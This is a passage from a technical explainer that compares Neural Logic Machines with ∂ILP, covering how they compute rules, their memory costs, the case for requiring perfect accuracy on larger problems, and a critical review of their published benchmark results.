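An NLM can compute both in two layers. The weights below are chosen by hand to keep the arithmetic simple, and a trained network's weights would be less tidy.

Reduce can only remove the last variable, and the rule for Clear needs to remove the first variable of On. Reducing On(X,Y) directly would show whether X sits on something, when the rule needs to know whether something sits on X. Layer 1 therefore swaps the arguments and negates the result, which gives a predicate we can call Free(X,Y), "Y is not on X". It also makes a copy of IsGround, called Ground, for the next layer to use:

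```
Free(X,Y)   = sigmoid( 5 − 10 · On(Y,X) )
Ground(X)   = sigmoid( 10 · IsGround(X) − 5 )
```

Layer 2 reduces Free with the minimum and combines the result with Ground:

```
Clear(X)    = min over Y of Free(X,Y)
Moveable(X) = sigmoid( 10 · Clear(X) − 10 · Ground(X) − 5 )
```

The sigmoid of 5 is 0.993 and the sigmoid of −5 is 0.007, so Free is 0.993 where Y is not on X and 0.007 where it is.

| X | Free(X,Y) for the other three objects | Clear(X) | Ground(X) | Moveable(X) |
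|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b: 0.993, c: 0.993, ground: 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| b | a: 0.007, c: 0.993, ground: 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| c | a: 0.993, b: 0.993, ground: 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| ground | a: 0.993, b: 0.007, c: 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.000 |

The network correctly picks out a and c. If a fourth block, d, is placed on top of a, the table for On grows from 12 entries to 20, but the formulas stay the same. Free(a,d) is 0.007, so Clear(a) falls to 0.007 and a is no longer moveable, while d gets the value 0.992. No weight is specific to d or depends on the number of blocks.

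### Running on any number of objects

The whole network has the same number of weights for any number of objects, because each unit applies the same small network to every tuple. In a middle layer of a breadth-3 network with 8 predicates per arity, the small networks have 24, 32, 64 and 96 inputs for arities 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each has 8 outputs, and each output has one weight per input plus a constant. The layer therefore has 200 + 264 + 520 + 776 = 1,760 weights, whether the problem has 20 objects or 100. By contrast, Grus's FizzBuzz network could not accept a number with eleven binary digits.

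A trained network can run on a larger problem and still give wrong answers. Suppose an NLM is trained to recognize clear blocks using only worlds with two blocks. The correct rule fits all of these worlds, but so does this wrong one: a block is clear if it sits on another block, or if no block sits on another block. An NLM can represent the wrong rule by using a predicate of arity 0 for the condition about the whole world. Neither rule makes any training errors, so gradient descent might find either. In a tower of three blocks, the wrong rule classifies the middle block as clear.

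Reduce takes a maximum or minimum, so its results stay between 0 and 1 however many objects there are. This avoids one problem with adding up values over all objects. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks* that the range of possible sums grows with the size of the problem, so later layers could receive numbers larger than any in training.

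The drawback is that a maximum cannot count. With sums, a network could find the nodes with exactly two outgoing edges by adding up each node's edges, which involves only pairs of nodes. Dong and colleagues' rule for this property, which they call 2-OutDegree, needs four variables:

```
2-OutDegree(A) ← there are B and C such that, for all D,
                 HasEdge(A,B), HasEdge(A,C), not HasEdge(A,D)
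```

The four variables stand for different nodes. Dong and colleagues used a network of breadth 4 for this task, and breadth 2 or 3 for all other tasks.

### Which rules an NLM can represent

Tables for pairs and triples let an NLM represent relations that simpler networks cannot. Luo and colleagues give the example of a graph with six nodes that form two separate triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6. Many graph networks store values only for single nodes and update each node's values using those of its neighbors. Every node here has the same surroundings, so all six always have the same values, and the network cannot distinguish nodes 1, 2 and 3, which form a triangle, from nodes 4, 2 and 3, which do not. An NLM of breadth 3 has a separate entry for each triple, so it can check whether all three edges are present.

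Dong and colleagues prove that an NLM can carry out forward chaining with any set of definite clauses that has no recursion, if it has enough layers, breadth and predicates per layer. Their proof constructs the network. For the rule grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y), the steps are:

1. Expand each condition to cover all three variables, so that parent(X,Z) and parent(Z,Y) both become predicates of triples.
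2. Permute the arguments to line up the two conditions with Z last, and use the small network to compute "and". The result is a predicate both(X,Y,Z).
3. Reduce with the maximum over Z, which gives grandparent(X,Y).
4. If the head has a variable that the body lacks, add it with another Expand. The grandparent rule has no such variable.

The first two steps fit into one layer and the reduction happens at the start of the next, so the rule takes two layers. It needs breadth 3, although its predicates all have arity 2, because it involves three people at once.

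The proof orders a set of rules so that each rule uses only predicates defined earlier, and stacks their networks in that order. If several rules have the same head, an extra step joins their results with "or". Rules that do not depend on each other can share layers. The nine hand-written rules for whether a block should be moved fit into four layers of breadth 2 this way, and Dong and colleagues gave their blocks-world network seven layers.

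The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. It covers rules that ∂ILP cannot express. For example, the friendship rule from Cropper and Tourret, in which two people have two common friends who are also friends with each other, has four variables, so an NLM of breadth 4 can represent it.

An NLM can also express rules that definite clauses can't, because it has "not" and "for all". ∂ILP's rules are definite clauses, so adding a fact can never remove a conclusion. This means no ∂ILP program can define Clear from the On facts, because putting d on top of a adds a fact to On, and a stops being clear.

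### What the lack of recursion costs

The proof excludes recursive rules, such as the usual definition of reachability in a graph. Dong and colleagues left these to future work. An NLM can only approximate reachability by following paths up to some maximum length. The most direct method joins two shorter paths at a middle node Z. One layer computes, for every triple of nodes X, Y and Z, whether there is a path from X to Z and a path from Z to Y. The next layer removes Z and adds the paths that were already known. Each pair of layers doubles the maximum length. Starting from single edges, 4 layers cover paths of up to 4 edges, and 8 layers cover up to 16.

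Dong and colleagues chose graph tasks that fit a fixed depth: deciding whether a path of at most 4 edges connects two nodes, using 4 layers, and whether a path of at most 6 edges does, using 8 layers. If the nodes form a line, general reachability needs 12 layers for 50 nodes and 20 layers for 1,000, since the two ends are 49 and 999 edges apart. Adding layers to a trained NLM would not help, because each layer has its own weights and the new ones would be untrained. A program extracted from ∂ILP does not have this depth limit.

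Some tasks avoid the problem by repeating the computation outside the network. To sort an array, the NLM chooses two slots to swap, then runs again on the changed array. Whether two slots are out of order depends only on those two slots, so a longer array needs more runs but no more layers. Dong and colleagues used three layers for sorting. Finding the shortest path also proceeds one move at a time, but choosing the right move requires reasoning about the whole distance to the target, so they limited that distance.

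Luo and colleagues instead use the same weights in every layer. They prove that this loses no expressive power if the layers are wide enough. A network with D different layers, each W numbers wide, can become a single layer of width (D+1)(W+1) that runs D times. For example, four layers of width 8 become one layer of width 45. The number of repetitions can then grow with the number of objects, so an NLM can represent reachability in graphs of any size. But a shared layer that only imitates four different layers does nothing useful after the fourth repetition, so to be right on longer paths, the network must have learned a step that still works when it runs more often than in training.

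### The price of breadth

Running an NLM once takes O(m^B · D · C²) operations, where C is the largest number of predicates that a layer produces for one arity. The largest tables have about m^B entries, there are D layers, and computing each entry takes C weighted sums, each over O(C) inputs. The number of weights grows only as O(D · C²).

The formula treats the breadth as a small constant and leaves out the factor from permuting the arguments. Three objects can be ordered in 6 ways and four in 24, so the small network for arity 4 has many more inputs than the one for arity 3.

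The next table gives the memory for a middle layer of breadth 3 with 8 predicates per arity, using four bytes per number. The last column gives the memory for the inputs to the small network for triples, which receives 96 values per triple.

| Objects | Triples | The layer's 8 tables of arity 3 | Inputs to the small network for triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,840 | 0.2 megabytes | 2.6 megabytes |
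| 50 | 117,600 | 3.8 megabytes | 45 megabytes |
| 1,000 | 997,002,000 | 32 gigabytes | 383 gigabytes |

These figures are for one layer and one problem. Training needs more memory, because computing gradients requires keeping the results of every layer. Dong and colleagues say the number of objects should stay small, for example "< 1000". Memory is much less of a problem at breadth 2, where 8 tables for pairs of 1,000 objects take only 32 megabytes.

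At breadth 4, an NLM reaches the memory limit on smaller problems. A graph of 50 nodes has 5.5 million ordered sets of four different nodes, and their inputs take 8.5 gigabytes in a single layer. In *Differentiable Logic Machines*, Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021) measured how much memory trained networks used on the 2-OutDegree task as the number of nodes grew, and found that the NLM quickly ran out of memory.

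Xiao and colleagues could not train an NLM on family trees of 2,000 people with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. They observed that most entries in the tables are unnecessary, because very few pairs of people are grandparent and grandchild, and a rule about them involves only a few relatives. Their version, SpaLoc, stores only the entries that matter. It learns an importance score for each tuple, drops those scoring below 0.05, and trains on small samples of the graph. SpaLoc reduced the memory needed to learn who is whose uncle in a tree of 200 people from 3,846 megabytes to 214. They also trained it on graphs of more than 10,000 nodes. They acknowledge that SpaLoc may do badly when a conclusion depends on a long chain of relations, such as whether two people are fifth cousins.

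Breadth may also make training harder. According to *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026), a paper on planning problems, networks that compute values for tuples of objects need a lot of data and are hard to train. One such network can in principle express any relation that needs three variables, but on planning problems that two variables cannot describe, it often does worse than less expressive networks that need less computation.

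### No templates and no readable rules

The number of objects limits both systems, but the NLM can handle many more predicates than ∂ILP because it gives a weight to each table that could appear as a condition in a rule, not to each combination of tables. Suppose there are 64 such tables. In Zimmer and colleagues' comparison, an approach like ∂ILP's needs 2,016 weights for rules with two conditions and 41,664 for rules with three. An NLM needs 64 weights for each new predicate, and it can combine any number of the tables.

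The blocks-world network produces 8 predicates for each of three arities in each of seven layers, 168 in all, while ∂ILP's templates typically allow one or a few auxiliary predicates. Nobody has to specify what the NLM's predicates may depend on, beyond the restriction to neighboring arities.

Dong and colleagues set the depth by hand for each task, from 3 layers for sorting to 8 for paths of up to 6 edges. In some tasks, including the blocks world, they also added *residual connections*, which supply the input facts to every layer. Without them, the four earlier layers must carry forward any input fact needed in layer 5, which takes up one of the 8 predicates in each.

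In the blocks world, the neural logic machine also had some knowledge of the task built in. Each block appears as one object in the current arrangement and as another in the target arrangement. The machine joined its last layer's results for the two objects that represent the same block, and a further small network used them to choose the move. This builds in which objects belong together, but it is much less help than a template that fixes the form of every rule.

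The rules an NLM learns are hard to read because each rule is spread over many weights, each connecting one table of numbers to another. In the hand-made example above, Moveable depends on two tables with clear meanings, but in a trained network of breadth 3 it might depend on 32 tables in varying degrees, each of them a similar mixture of tables from the layer before.

Zimmer and colleagues replaced the small networks with logical operations that choose among the tables, so that a person can read the result. According to *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025), this change makes the model more interpretable but requires more computation. Dong and colleagues could not check the original NLM's rules by reading them, so they estimated the model's accuracy from randomly generated test problems.

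## Why is anything below 100 per cent on larger problems counted as a failure?

Researchers use the scores of ∂ILP and the neural logic machine on larger problems as evidence of which rule the system learned. The correct rule would make no errors, so they treat even a score of 99 per cent as a sign that something went wrong in training. By contrast, an image classifier that gets 99 per cent of its test pictures right is usually a good one.

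### An error points to a different rule

A system that had learned exactly the grandparent rule would score 100 per cent on families of any size. If a system scores 100 per cent on families of 20 and 99 per cent on families of 100, it must have learned something else that gives the same answers as the rule in small families.

Errors of this kind can multiply quickly as problems get larger. Under the wrong rule from the last section, a block is clear if it sits on another block, or if no block sits on another. In a single tower, this rule is right about the top and bottom blocks and wrong about every block between them. It makes no errors in a tower of 2 blocks, one in a tower of 3, and 8 in a tower of 10. So a score of 99 per cent at one size is a poor guide to the score at the next.

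The definition of an ILP problem is just as strict, and Evans and Grefenstette say it leaves "no room for error". But it covers only the examples in the problem, so the wrong rule for clear blocks would satisfy it if every example came from a world with two blocks. Requiring 100 per cent on larger problems is a much stronger demand because it applies the same strictness to examples the learner has never seen.

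### Small error rates compound

Small error rates also matter in practice, because larger problems give a system more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a system decides, for every ordered pair of distinct nodes in a graph, whether a path leads from the first to the second, and gets 99.9 per cent of pairs right. A graph of 50 nodes has 2,450 such pairs. If the errors are independent, the chance that the system gets the whole graph right is 0.999 to the power of 2,450, or about 9 per cent.

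| Accuracy per pair | 10 nodes (90 pairs) | 50 nodes (2,450 pairs) | 100 nodes (9,900 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 9% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 78% | 37% |

In practice, a wrong rule tends to make its errors in particular kinds of graph, so more graphs would be entirely right than the table suggests, though the average would still be about two and a half wrong pairs per 50-node graph. One wrong pair can also cause others. If a system wrongly concludes that a path leads from a to b, and then joins paths, every node that leads to a will seem to lead to every node that b leads to.

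Accuracy per pair can also look high because most pairs are easy. Dong and colleagues compared the NLM with a memory network, a neural network that answers questions by looking up facts in a stored list. When recognising maternal great-uncles in family trees of 100 people, the memory network was right about 98.4 per cent of pairs, but it scored only 81.7 per cent on an average that gives true and false pairs equal weight. Since very few pairs are true, the two figures imply that it recognised only about 65 per cent of the real great-uncles. A system that always answered "no" would also be right about nearly every pair.

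Errors compound less when a system acts in steps and can repair its mistakes. In the blocks world, Dong and colleagues allowed four moves per block, or 200 moves for 50 blocks, and the NLM needed 84 on average, so it could waste some moves and still finish. A score of 100 per cent there means that it completed every problem, even if some of its moves were wrong.

### The pass mark in the two papers

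Evans and Grefenstette count a training run as successful only if its mean squared error on unseen data is below 0.0001. An answer that is confidently wrong has a squared error of 1, so one such answer fails the run unless the test has more than 10,000 answers. Their tests were far smaller. For "fizz", they trained on the numbers 0 to 6 and tested on 7, 8 and 9.

Evans and Grefenstette call ∂ILP "doomed to generalise", and they expect a program that fits the training data to go on working for integers of any size. But a rule that applies to every integer can still be wrong, such as one under which any number that comes after another number is even. They acknowledge that training sometimes ends with a wrong program, and they suggest running it, say, 100 times and keeping the program with the lowest training loss. This removes programs that don't fit the training data, but they rely on the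 narrow limits of the template to exclude wrong programs that do fit.

Dong and colleagues applied this standard during training. For the blocks world, sorting and shortest paths, they grouped training problems into lessons by number of objects. The blocks world has 11 lessons, from 2 blocks to 12. At intervals the network takes an exam on new problems from its three most recent lessons, and it moves on only if it passes. The pass mark in the first blocks-world lesson is 95 per cent. It rises by half a point per lesson to 100 per cent in the final exam because, they write, "we want a perfect model". A network that passes the final exam has *graduated*.

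For the family-tree and graph tasks, a model usually graduates only if its training loss falls below 0.000001. Each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss before averaging, so this threshold allows at most one error in about 690,000 answers. Dong and colleagues therefore require near-perfect results on problems of the sizes used in training, then test whether the model does as well on larger ones.

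### The Neural GPU

The expectation of perfect scores predates both systems. It comes from research on neural networks that learn algorithms, above all the Neural GPU. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced this network, which stores its input in a grid of numbers and repeatedly updates every cell from its neighbours, using the same weights each time. A longer input gets more rounds of updates, whereas an NLM has a fixed number of layers.

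Kaiser and Sutskever trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits and tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. They counted an answer as correct only if every bit was right. This is a harsh measure for long numbers, since a network that got each bit right 99.9 per cent of the time would add two 2,000-bit numbers correctly only about 14 per cent of the time. The results for addition were:

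| Length of the numbers | Neural GPU | Recurrent network with a stack memory | Recurrent network with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Neural GPU also multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without "a single error", but usually only a few of the 729 models trained in the search did so well. The table strongly supports requiring 100 per cent accuracy on larger problems, because the three networks were indistinguishable at 20 bits, yet the accuracy of the two that had not learned to add fell sharply on slightly longer numbers.

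Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) give the clearest argument for requiring 100 per cent in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*. They argue that a simple algorithm has a definite output for every possible input, so a good enough learner should find the algorithm itself and be right on all inputs, including those that rarely occur in the training data. They then showed that their own Neural GPUs did not meet this standard. The networks were right on more than 99 per cent of random inputs much longer than those in training, but they failed when a digit had to be carried a long way, as in 999,999 + 1.

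With random binary numbers, the chance that a carry passes through 20 digits is about one in a million, so a test on random numbers will almost never include one. The random tests therefore checked whether the networks could handle more objects (longer numbers), but hardly checked whether they could handle deeper inference (longer carries). When Price and colleagues added long carries to the training data, which had only 20-digit numbers, the networks usually handled carries of 20 digits and failed at 30.

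They also trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition from different random starting points. In 94 per cent of them, the error rate passed 50 per cent when a carry reached 7 to 9 digits, while the best network handled carries of up to 112 digits. A multiplication network could multiply 2 by 2, but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. With such zeros, it got 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits wrong.

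Researchers on the Neural GPU did not always require 100 per cent accuracy. Price and colleagues counted a training run as successful if it got more than 99 per cent of the longer problems right. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) reported that all their trained models generalised to inputs 100 times longer "with less than 1% error".

Madsen and Johansen (2019) defended the stricter view in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, a paper on networks designed to learn exact arithmetic. A network can extrapolate perfectly only if it has learned the exact underlying logic, and it is hard to tell from an average error whether it has done so. They proposed scoring each run as a success or failure and reporting the share of successes.

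### What a test without errors can show

No finite number of tests can show that a system is perfect. If it fails on a fraction p of problems, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p) to the power of n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, which is roughly 3 divided by n. These are the figures for the tests of the NLM:

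| Test | Problems without an error | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final exam in sorting | 200 | 1.5% |
| Reported score on each task | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Final exam in the blocks world | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Extra check in the blocks world | 100,000 | 0.003% |

The exam figures are somewhat optimistic. A network that fails can train further and retake the exam, so an imperfect one has several chances to pass by luck.

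As an extra check, Dong and colleagues tested one trained blocks-world model on 100,000 random problems, and it solved them all. They concluded with 99.7 per cent confidence that its accuracy was at least 99.98 per cent. Their formula was conservative, and a direct calculation gives at least 99.994 per cent at the same confidence. They don't state how many blocks the problems had, so the result cannot be tied to a particular size.

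Because one wrong pair makes a whole graph wrong, tests on whole graphs can detect very small error rates. If a system gets 1,000 graphs of 50 nodes entirely right, and its errors are independent, its error rate per pair is probably below one in 800,000.

The more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to problems like those in the test. Dong and colleagues generate a blocks world by adding one block at a time and putting it on the ground or on a clear block, chosen at random. Fifty blocks form a single tower only if each of the last 49 lands on top of the tower. The chance of this is about one in 560 trillion, so even 100,000 random worlds almost certainly wouldn't include one. There is no particular reason to expect an NLM to fail on such a tower, because its input already records which of any two blocks is higher, so a taller tower doesn't need a longer chain of inference. But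 random tests can't show whether it would fail, just as they couldn't for long carries.

Generalization can be proved instead of estimated from a sample of problems. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) proved that their learned programs had "perfect generalization" in the literal sense, after checking them on a set of inputs that covered every case.

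Even a system that is always right may not have learned the intended concepts. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If it learned to classify pedestrians as red lights, it would still stop every time it should. The mistake would matter only if someone reused those concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people.

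### Where the bar does not fit

Counting anything below 100 per cent as a failure makes sense only if an exact rule exists and the inputs and labels are right. If 5 per cent of the test labels are wrong, the correct rule scores 95 per cent, and a system that scores 100 per cent has reproduced the mistakes.

When the inputs are images, an error doesn't necessarily mean that the learned rule is wrong. When Evans and Grefenstette gave ∂ILP pairs of handwritten digits, their image classifier was right about 98 per cent of digits, and so about 96 per cent of pairs. They therefore counted a run as successful if it reached 96 per cent. The effect grows with the number of images. A classifier with the same accuracy would read all 50 digits in a 50-node graph correctly only about 36 per cent of the time, so a system with a flawless rule could still do worse on larger graphs. A fair test compares the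 system's score with what the correct rule would get from the same imperfect readings. Dong and colleagues' 99.4 per cent on 50-node graphs with handwritten digits is not a failure in the sense that 99.4 per cent on exact inputs would be.

Many tasks have no exact rule to find. Dong and colleagues mention health care as a field where inputs such as blood pressure are numbers rather than true or false. Any rule that predicts illness from blood pressure will have exceptions, and a system that fits every patient in its training data has probably memorised some of them.

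### How "perfect" lost its qualifications

Dong and colleagues claim "perfect generalization in a number of tasks" in their abstract, and explain in their appendix that the evidence is a sample and that only four in ten blocks-world runs graduated. Later papers have tended to repeat the claim without these qualifications. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a study of how such models use computer hardware, Susskind, Arden and colleagues (2021) write that NLMs "achieve perfect generalization in various tasks". They also describe the difficulty of going from small problems to large ones as "proven to be overcome", although Dong and colleagues had proved only that suitable weights exist. Marra and colleagues more carefully write that NLMs have "demonstrated generalization from small training instances to larger ones". They call such results encouraging and ask for research on when built-in logical structure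 helps.

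## How did the two systems score on problems larger than those they trained on?

In their best training runs, neither system made any errors on the larger test problems. Evans and Grefenstette tested only slightly beyond the training range, with a few extra numbers and a little more inference. Dong and colleagues used about five times as many objects as in training but kept the inference depth the same.

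### ∂ILP on new facts and bigger numbers

The 20 symbolic tasks for ∂ILP all need only a few examples. Six involve arithmetic (such as learning "less than" for the numbers 0 to 9), six family trees, six graphs and two lists. ∂ILP solved all 20 in at least some training runs, including three tasks on which the symbolic system Metagol ran out of time.

To score a run, Evans and Grefenstette gave the trained model a new set of background facts. They describe these facts for four of the tasks, and in two of the four the new problem was no larger than the old one. For the relation "father of", they trained ∂ILP on a family tree around Louis VII and Henry VIII, with two positive examples. It found this rule:

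```
father(X,Y) ← husband(X,Z), mother(Z,Y)
```

The test family had three people and one father. For cyclicity, training used two graphs and testing used a third, and no graph had more than six nodes. These tests show that the rules carry over to other people and graphs, but none of the tests involved larger problems.

The two tests with larger problems are both arithmetic. ∂ILP trained on the even numbers from 0 to 10 and was right about numbers above 10, though the paper gives no upper limit for the test. For "fizz", it trained on 0 to 6, and the test numbers were 7, 8 and 9. One of the programs it found is this, with clearer names for the invented predicates:

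```
fizz(X)    ← zero(X)
fizz(X)    ← fizz(Y), plus3(Y,X)
plus3(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), plus2(Z,Y)
plus2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

The test had three more numbers than the training data and needed one more round of inference, since forward chaining derives fizz(6) in the fourth round and fizz(9) in the fifth. It had only three true-or-false answers, so a model that guessed at random would pass one time in eight.

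Evans and Grefenstette nevertheless write that the learned rules are "robust to test data of any size". The evidence for this is the program itself rather than the test results. Under its rules, 0 is a fizz, any number three more than a fizz is a fizz, and nothing else is. The program is therefore right about every whole number, which no test could show.

But this argument applies only to the extracted program. With T = 5, the weighted model that Evans and Grefenstette scored could pass the test but would wrongly reject 12, which takes a sixth round.

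Evans and Grefenstette contrast ∂ILP's success with the failure of Grus's FizzBuzz network, but the two tests had little in common. Grus's network had to classify a hundred numbers, while ∂ILP had to classify three. The network received numbers as binary digits, in which multiples of 3 follow no obvious pattern. ∂ILP received a chain of successor facts, in which each multiple of 3 is three links after the previous one. Part of ∂ILP's advantage came from this choice of input.

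### Five times as many people or nodes

For the family-tree tasks, Dong and colleagues gave the NLM four relations (father, mother, son and daughter) and trained it to recognise others, such as "uncle". For the graph tasks, they gave it the edges and the colour of each node. They trained it on problems with 20 people or 10 nodes, and tested it on problems of the same size and on problems five times as large, with 100 people or 50 nodes.

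The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 random problems. The memory network has two scores for each test. The first counts all answers alike, and the second gives true and false cases equal weight.

| Task | Memory network, training size | Memory network, five times larger | ∂ILP, both sizes | NLM, both sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 99.9 / 99.9 | 59.8 / 65.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Has a sister | 86.3 / 85.5 | 59.8 / 66.4 | 100 | 100 |
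| Grandparent | 96.5 / 84.7 | 97.7 / 63.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Uncle | 96.3 / 85.8 | 96.0 / 64.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Maternal great-uncle | 99.7 / 98.4 | 98.4 / 81.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Next to a red node | 95.2 / 94.6 | 93.1 / 91.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Path of at most 4 edges | 92.3 / 90.5 | 81.3 / 88.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Path of at most 6 edges | 67.6 / 58.8 | 43.9 / 67.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Exactly 1 outgoing edge | 99.8 / 99.7 | 78.6 / 81.2 | 100 | 100 |
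| Exactly 2 outgoing edges | 81.4 / 61.8 | 96.7 / 87.7 | out of memory | 100 |

None of these tasks needs deeper inference when the problem grows. A grandparent is two links away in a family of any size, and the path tasks stop at 4 or 6 edges. The larger graphs also have much the same local structure as the small ones. Dong and colleagues placed the nodes at random in a square and joined each to a few of its nearest neighbours, so a node has about as many neighbours in a graph of 50 nodes as in one of 10.

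The number of irrelevant objects grows, which still tests an NLM because its Reduce operation takes a maximum over all the other objects. To decide whether someone has a sister, it takes the highest value among 99 other people instead of 19, and one wrongly high value is enough to produce a false conclusion. A network that gave false facts only somewhat low values in training could fail here, but the NLM did not.

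The scores are averages over people, nodes or pairs, so they are less strict than a count of whole problems solved. A tree of 100 people has 9,900 ordered pairs. If Dong and colleagues rounded the 100s to a tenth of a point, like the memory network's scores, a system could get about five pairs wrong in every tree and still score 100. Plain accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a system identifies rare relations, such as maternal great-uncle.

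### ∂ILP's scores in the same comparison

∂ILP matches the NLM's accuracy on nine of the ten tasks, but one of ∂ILP's scores is hard to explain. It reportedly scores 100 per cent at both sizes on identifying nodes with exactly one outgoing edge, a property that a node loses when it gains a second one. Definite clauses can't express a property that a new fact can take away. ∂ILP's weighted model can't either, because its products, maxima and weighted averages never fall when an input rises. ∂ILP therefore has no way to define "exactly one outgoing edge" from the edges.

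One possible explanation is that ∂ILP learned the opposite property, "at least two outgoing edges", and someone inverted its answers, which would work if every node had at least one edge. Dong and colleagues don't mention inverting answers, and they don't give the templates they used for ∂ILP.

"Has a sister" raises a smaller problem. The obvious rule, which looks for a daughter who shares a parent with X, counts an only daughter as her own sister. An NLM avoids this because its tables leave out entries that repeat an object. ∂ILP would need an extra "not equal" relation, which Evans and Grefenstette supplied for a similar task, "has at least two children". Dong and colleagues say only that they gave ∂ILP the input relations.

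Zimmer and colleagues later reused all ten tasks, but their results don't replicate those of either system. They copied both systems' scores from the NLM paper, in one case because ∂ILP's authors had not released their code.

Zimmer and colleagues ran one new baseline, dNL-ILP, which also learns logical rules by gradient descent. It scored 100 per cent at both sizes on four tasks, but on "exactly 2 outgoing edges" its score fell from 83 per cent on graphs of 10 nodes to 8 per cent on graphs of 50. Its developers had never tried it on standard ILP tasks, so Zimmer and colleagues had to choose its settings, and better ones might have helped. Still, the result suggests that a system built from logical operations can fail badly on larger problems if it has not learned the right rule.

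### Sorting, shortest paths and the blocks world

In the other three tasks, the NLM chooses one move at a time and learns by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the task, minus 0.01 for each move. Dong and colleagues trained it on arrays of 4 to 10 numbers, graphs of 3 to 12 nodes and worlds of 2 to 12 blocks, then tested it with 10 and 50 objects. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average number of moves in the solved ones.

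| Task | Memory network, 10 objects | Memory network, 50 objects | NLM, 10 objects | NLM, 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100%, 22 moves | 90%, 987 moves | 100%, 8 moves | 100%, 45 moves |
| Shortest path | 45%, 13 moves | 12%, 43 moves | 100%, 4 moves | 100%, 4 moves |
| Blocks world | 0% | 0% | 100%, 12 moves | 100%, 84 moves |

Completing a sort is easy here because the input already records which number in each pair is larger. Dong and colleagues point out that repeatedly swapping randomly chosen out-of-order pairs will eventually sort the array.

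The number of moves is more informative. A random array of 50 numbers has about 612 out-of-order pairs, so a method that only swaps neighbours needs about 612 swaps. If any two numbers can be swapped, the fewest possible is about 45 on average, and the NLM needed 45. It must have been putting numbers straight into their final places, as selection sort does when it swaps the smallest remaining number to the front. That requires comparing a number with all the others, so the learned rule worked on a longer array than any in training. The memory network's 987 moves exceed the number of out-of-order pairs, so many of its swaps were useless or made the order worse.

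In the shortest-path task, the 50-node graphs had more wrong routes than the training graphs, but the target was never further away. Dong and colleagues chose the distances to match an earlier experiment by other researchers.

In the blocks world, a simple strategy is to put every block on the ground and then build the target towers. In worlds generated the way Dong and colleagues generate theirs, this would take about 12 moves for 10 blocks and 81 for 50. The NLM averaged 12 and 84 moves. It solved every problem, as they claimed, but took no fewer moves than this strategy.

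It also had a lot of help, some of which removed difficulties that would otherwise have grown with the number of blocks:

- The input consisted of comparisons such as "left of" and "above" instead of coordinates, which spared the NLM both unfamiliar numbers and longer chains of inference in taller towers.
- Dong and colleagues matched each block with its copy in the target arrangement by hand.
- They trained the network on an additional task, predicting whether a move was valid or what its effect would be. The correct answers gave it a signal at every step, whereas the main reward came only at the end of a successful attempt.
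- A block placed on the ground always went to its own fixed position, so there was never any doubt about where it belonged.
- Besides working through lessons of increasing size, the network practised on problems it had failed, which made up 40 per cent of its training problems.

None of this reveals which block to move. But the system had a carefully prepared input and training schedule, so the result doesn't show that an NLM could learn the blocks world from coordinates and a reward alone.

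### How strong were the other baselines?

Dong and colleagues chose the memory network to represent neural networks without built-in logic. It names each object with a binary number from 0 to 255 and stores one entry for every pair of objects. It answers a question, such as whether person 37 has a father, by looking up entries four times in a row. A tree of 20 people has 380 entries and a tree of 100 has 9,900, so each lookup must find the relevant facts among 26 times as many entries.

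The effect of size is clearest on tasks that a baseline mastered at the training size. The memory network scored above 98 per cent on both measures at that size in only three of the ten family-tree and graph tasks: "has a father", "maternal great-uncle" and "exactly 1 outgoing edge". On the larger problems, its balanced scores on these tasks fell to 65, 82 and 81 per cent. This is good evidence that a network can do very well at one size without having learned the rule.

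On most of the other tasks, it had not learned the relation properly even at the training size. It scored zero in the blocks world with both 10 and 50 blocks, so we can't learn from that result how size affects it. On "exactly 2 outgoing edges" it did better on the larger graphs, which Dong and colleagues don't explain. They gave it as many training examples as the NLM and searched for better settings, but found that these made little difference.

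*Neural Logic Machines* takes its figures for other neural networks from earlier papers. The differentiable neural computer, a network that reads from and writes to an external memory, scored 81.8 per cent on maternal great-uncles and 55.3 per cent on shortest paths. The great-uncle scores aren't directly comparable, because the differentiable neural computer had to find the right person, whereas the NLM judged each pair of people separately. A graph neural network scored 99 per cent on a path-finding task, but it learned from correct answers, whereas the NLM learned by trial and error.

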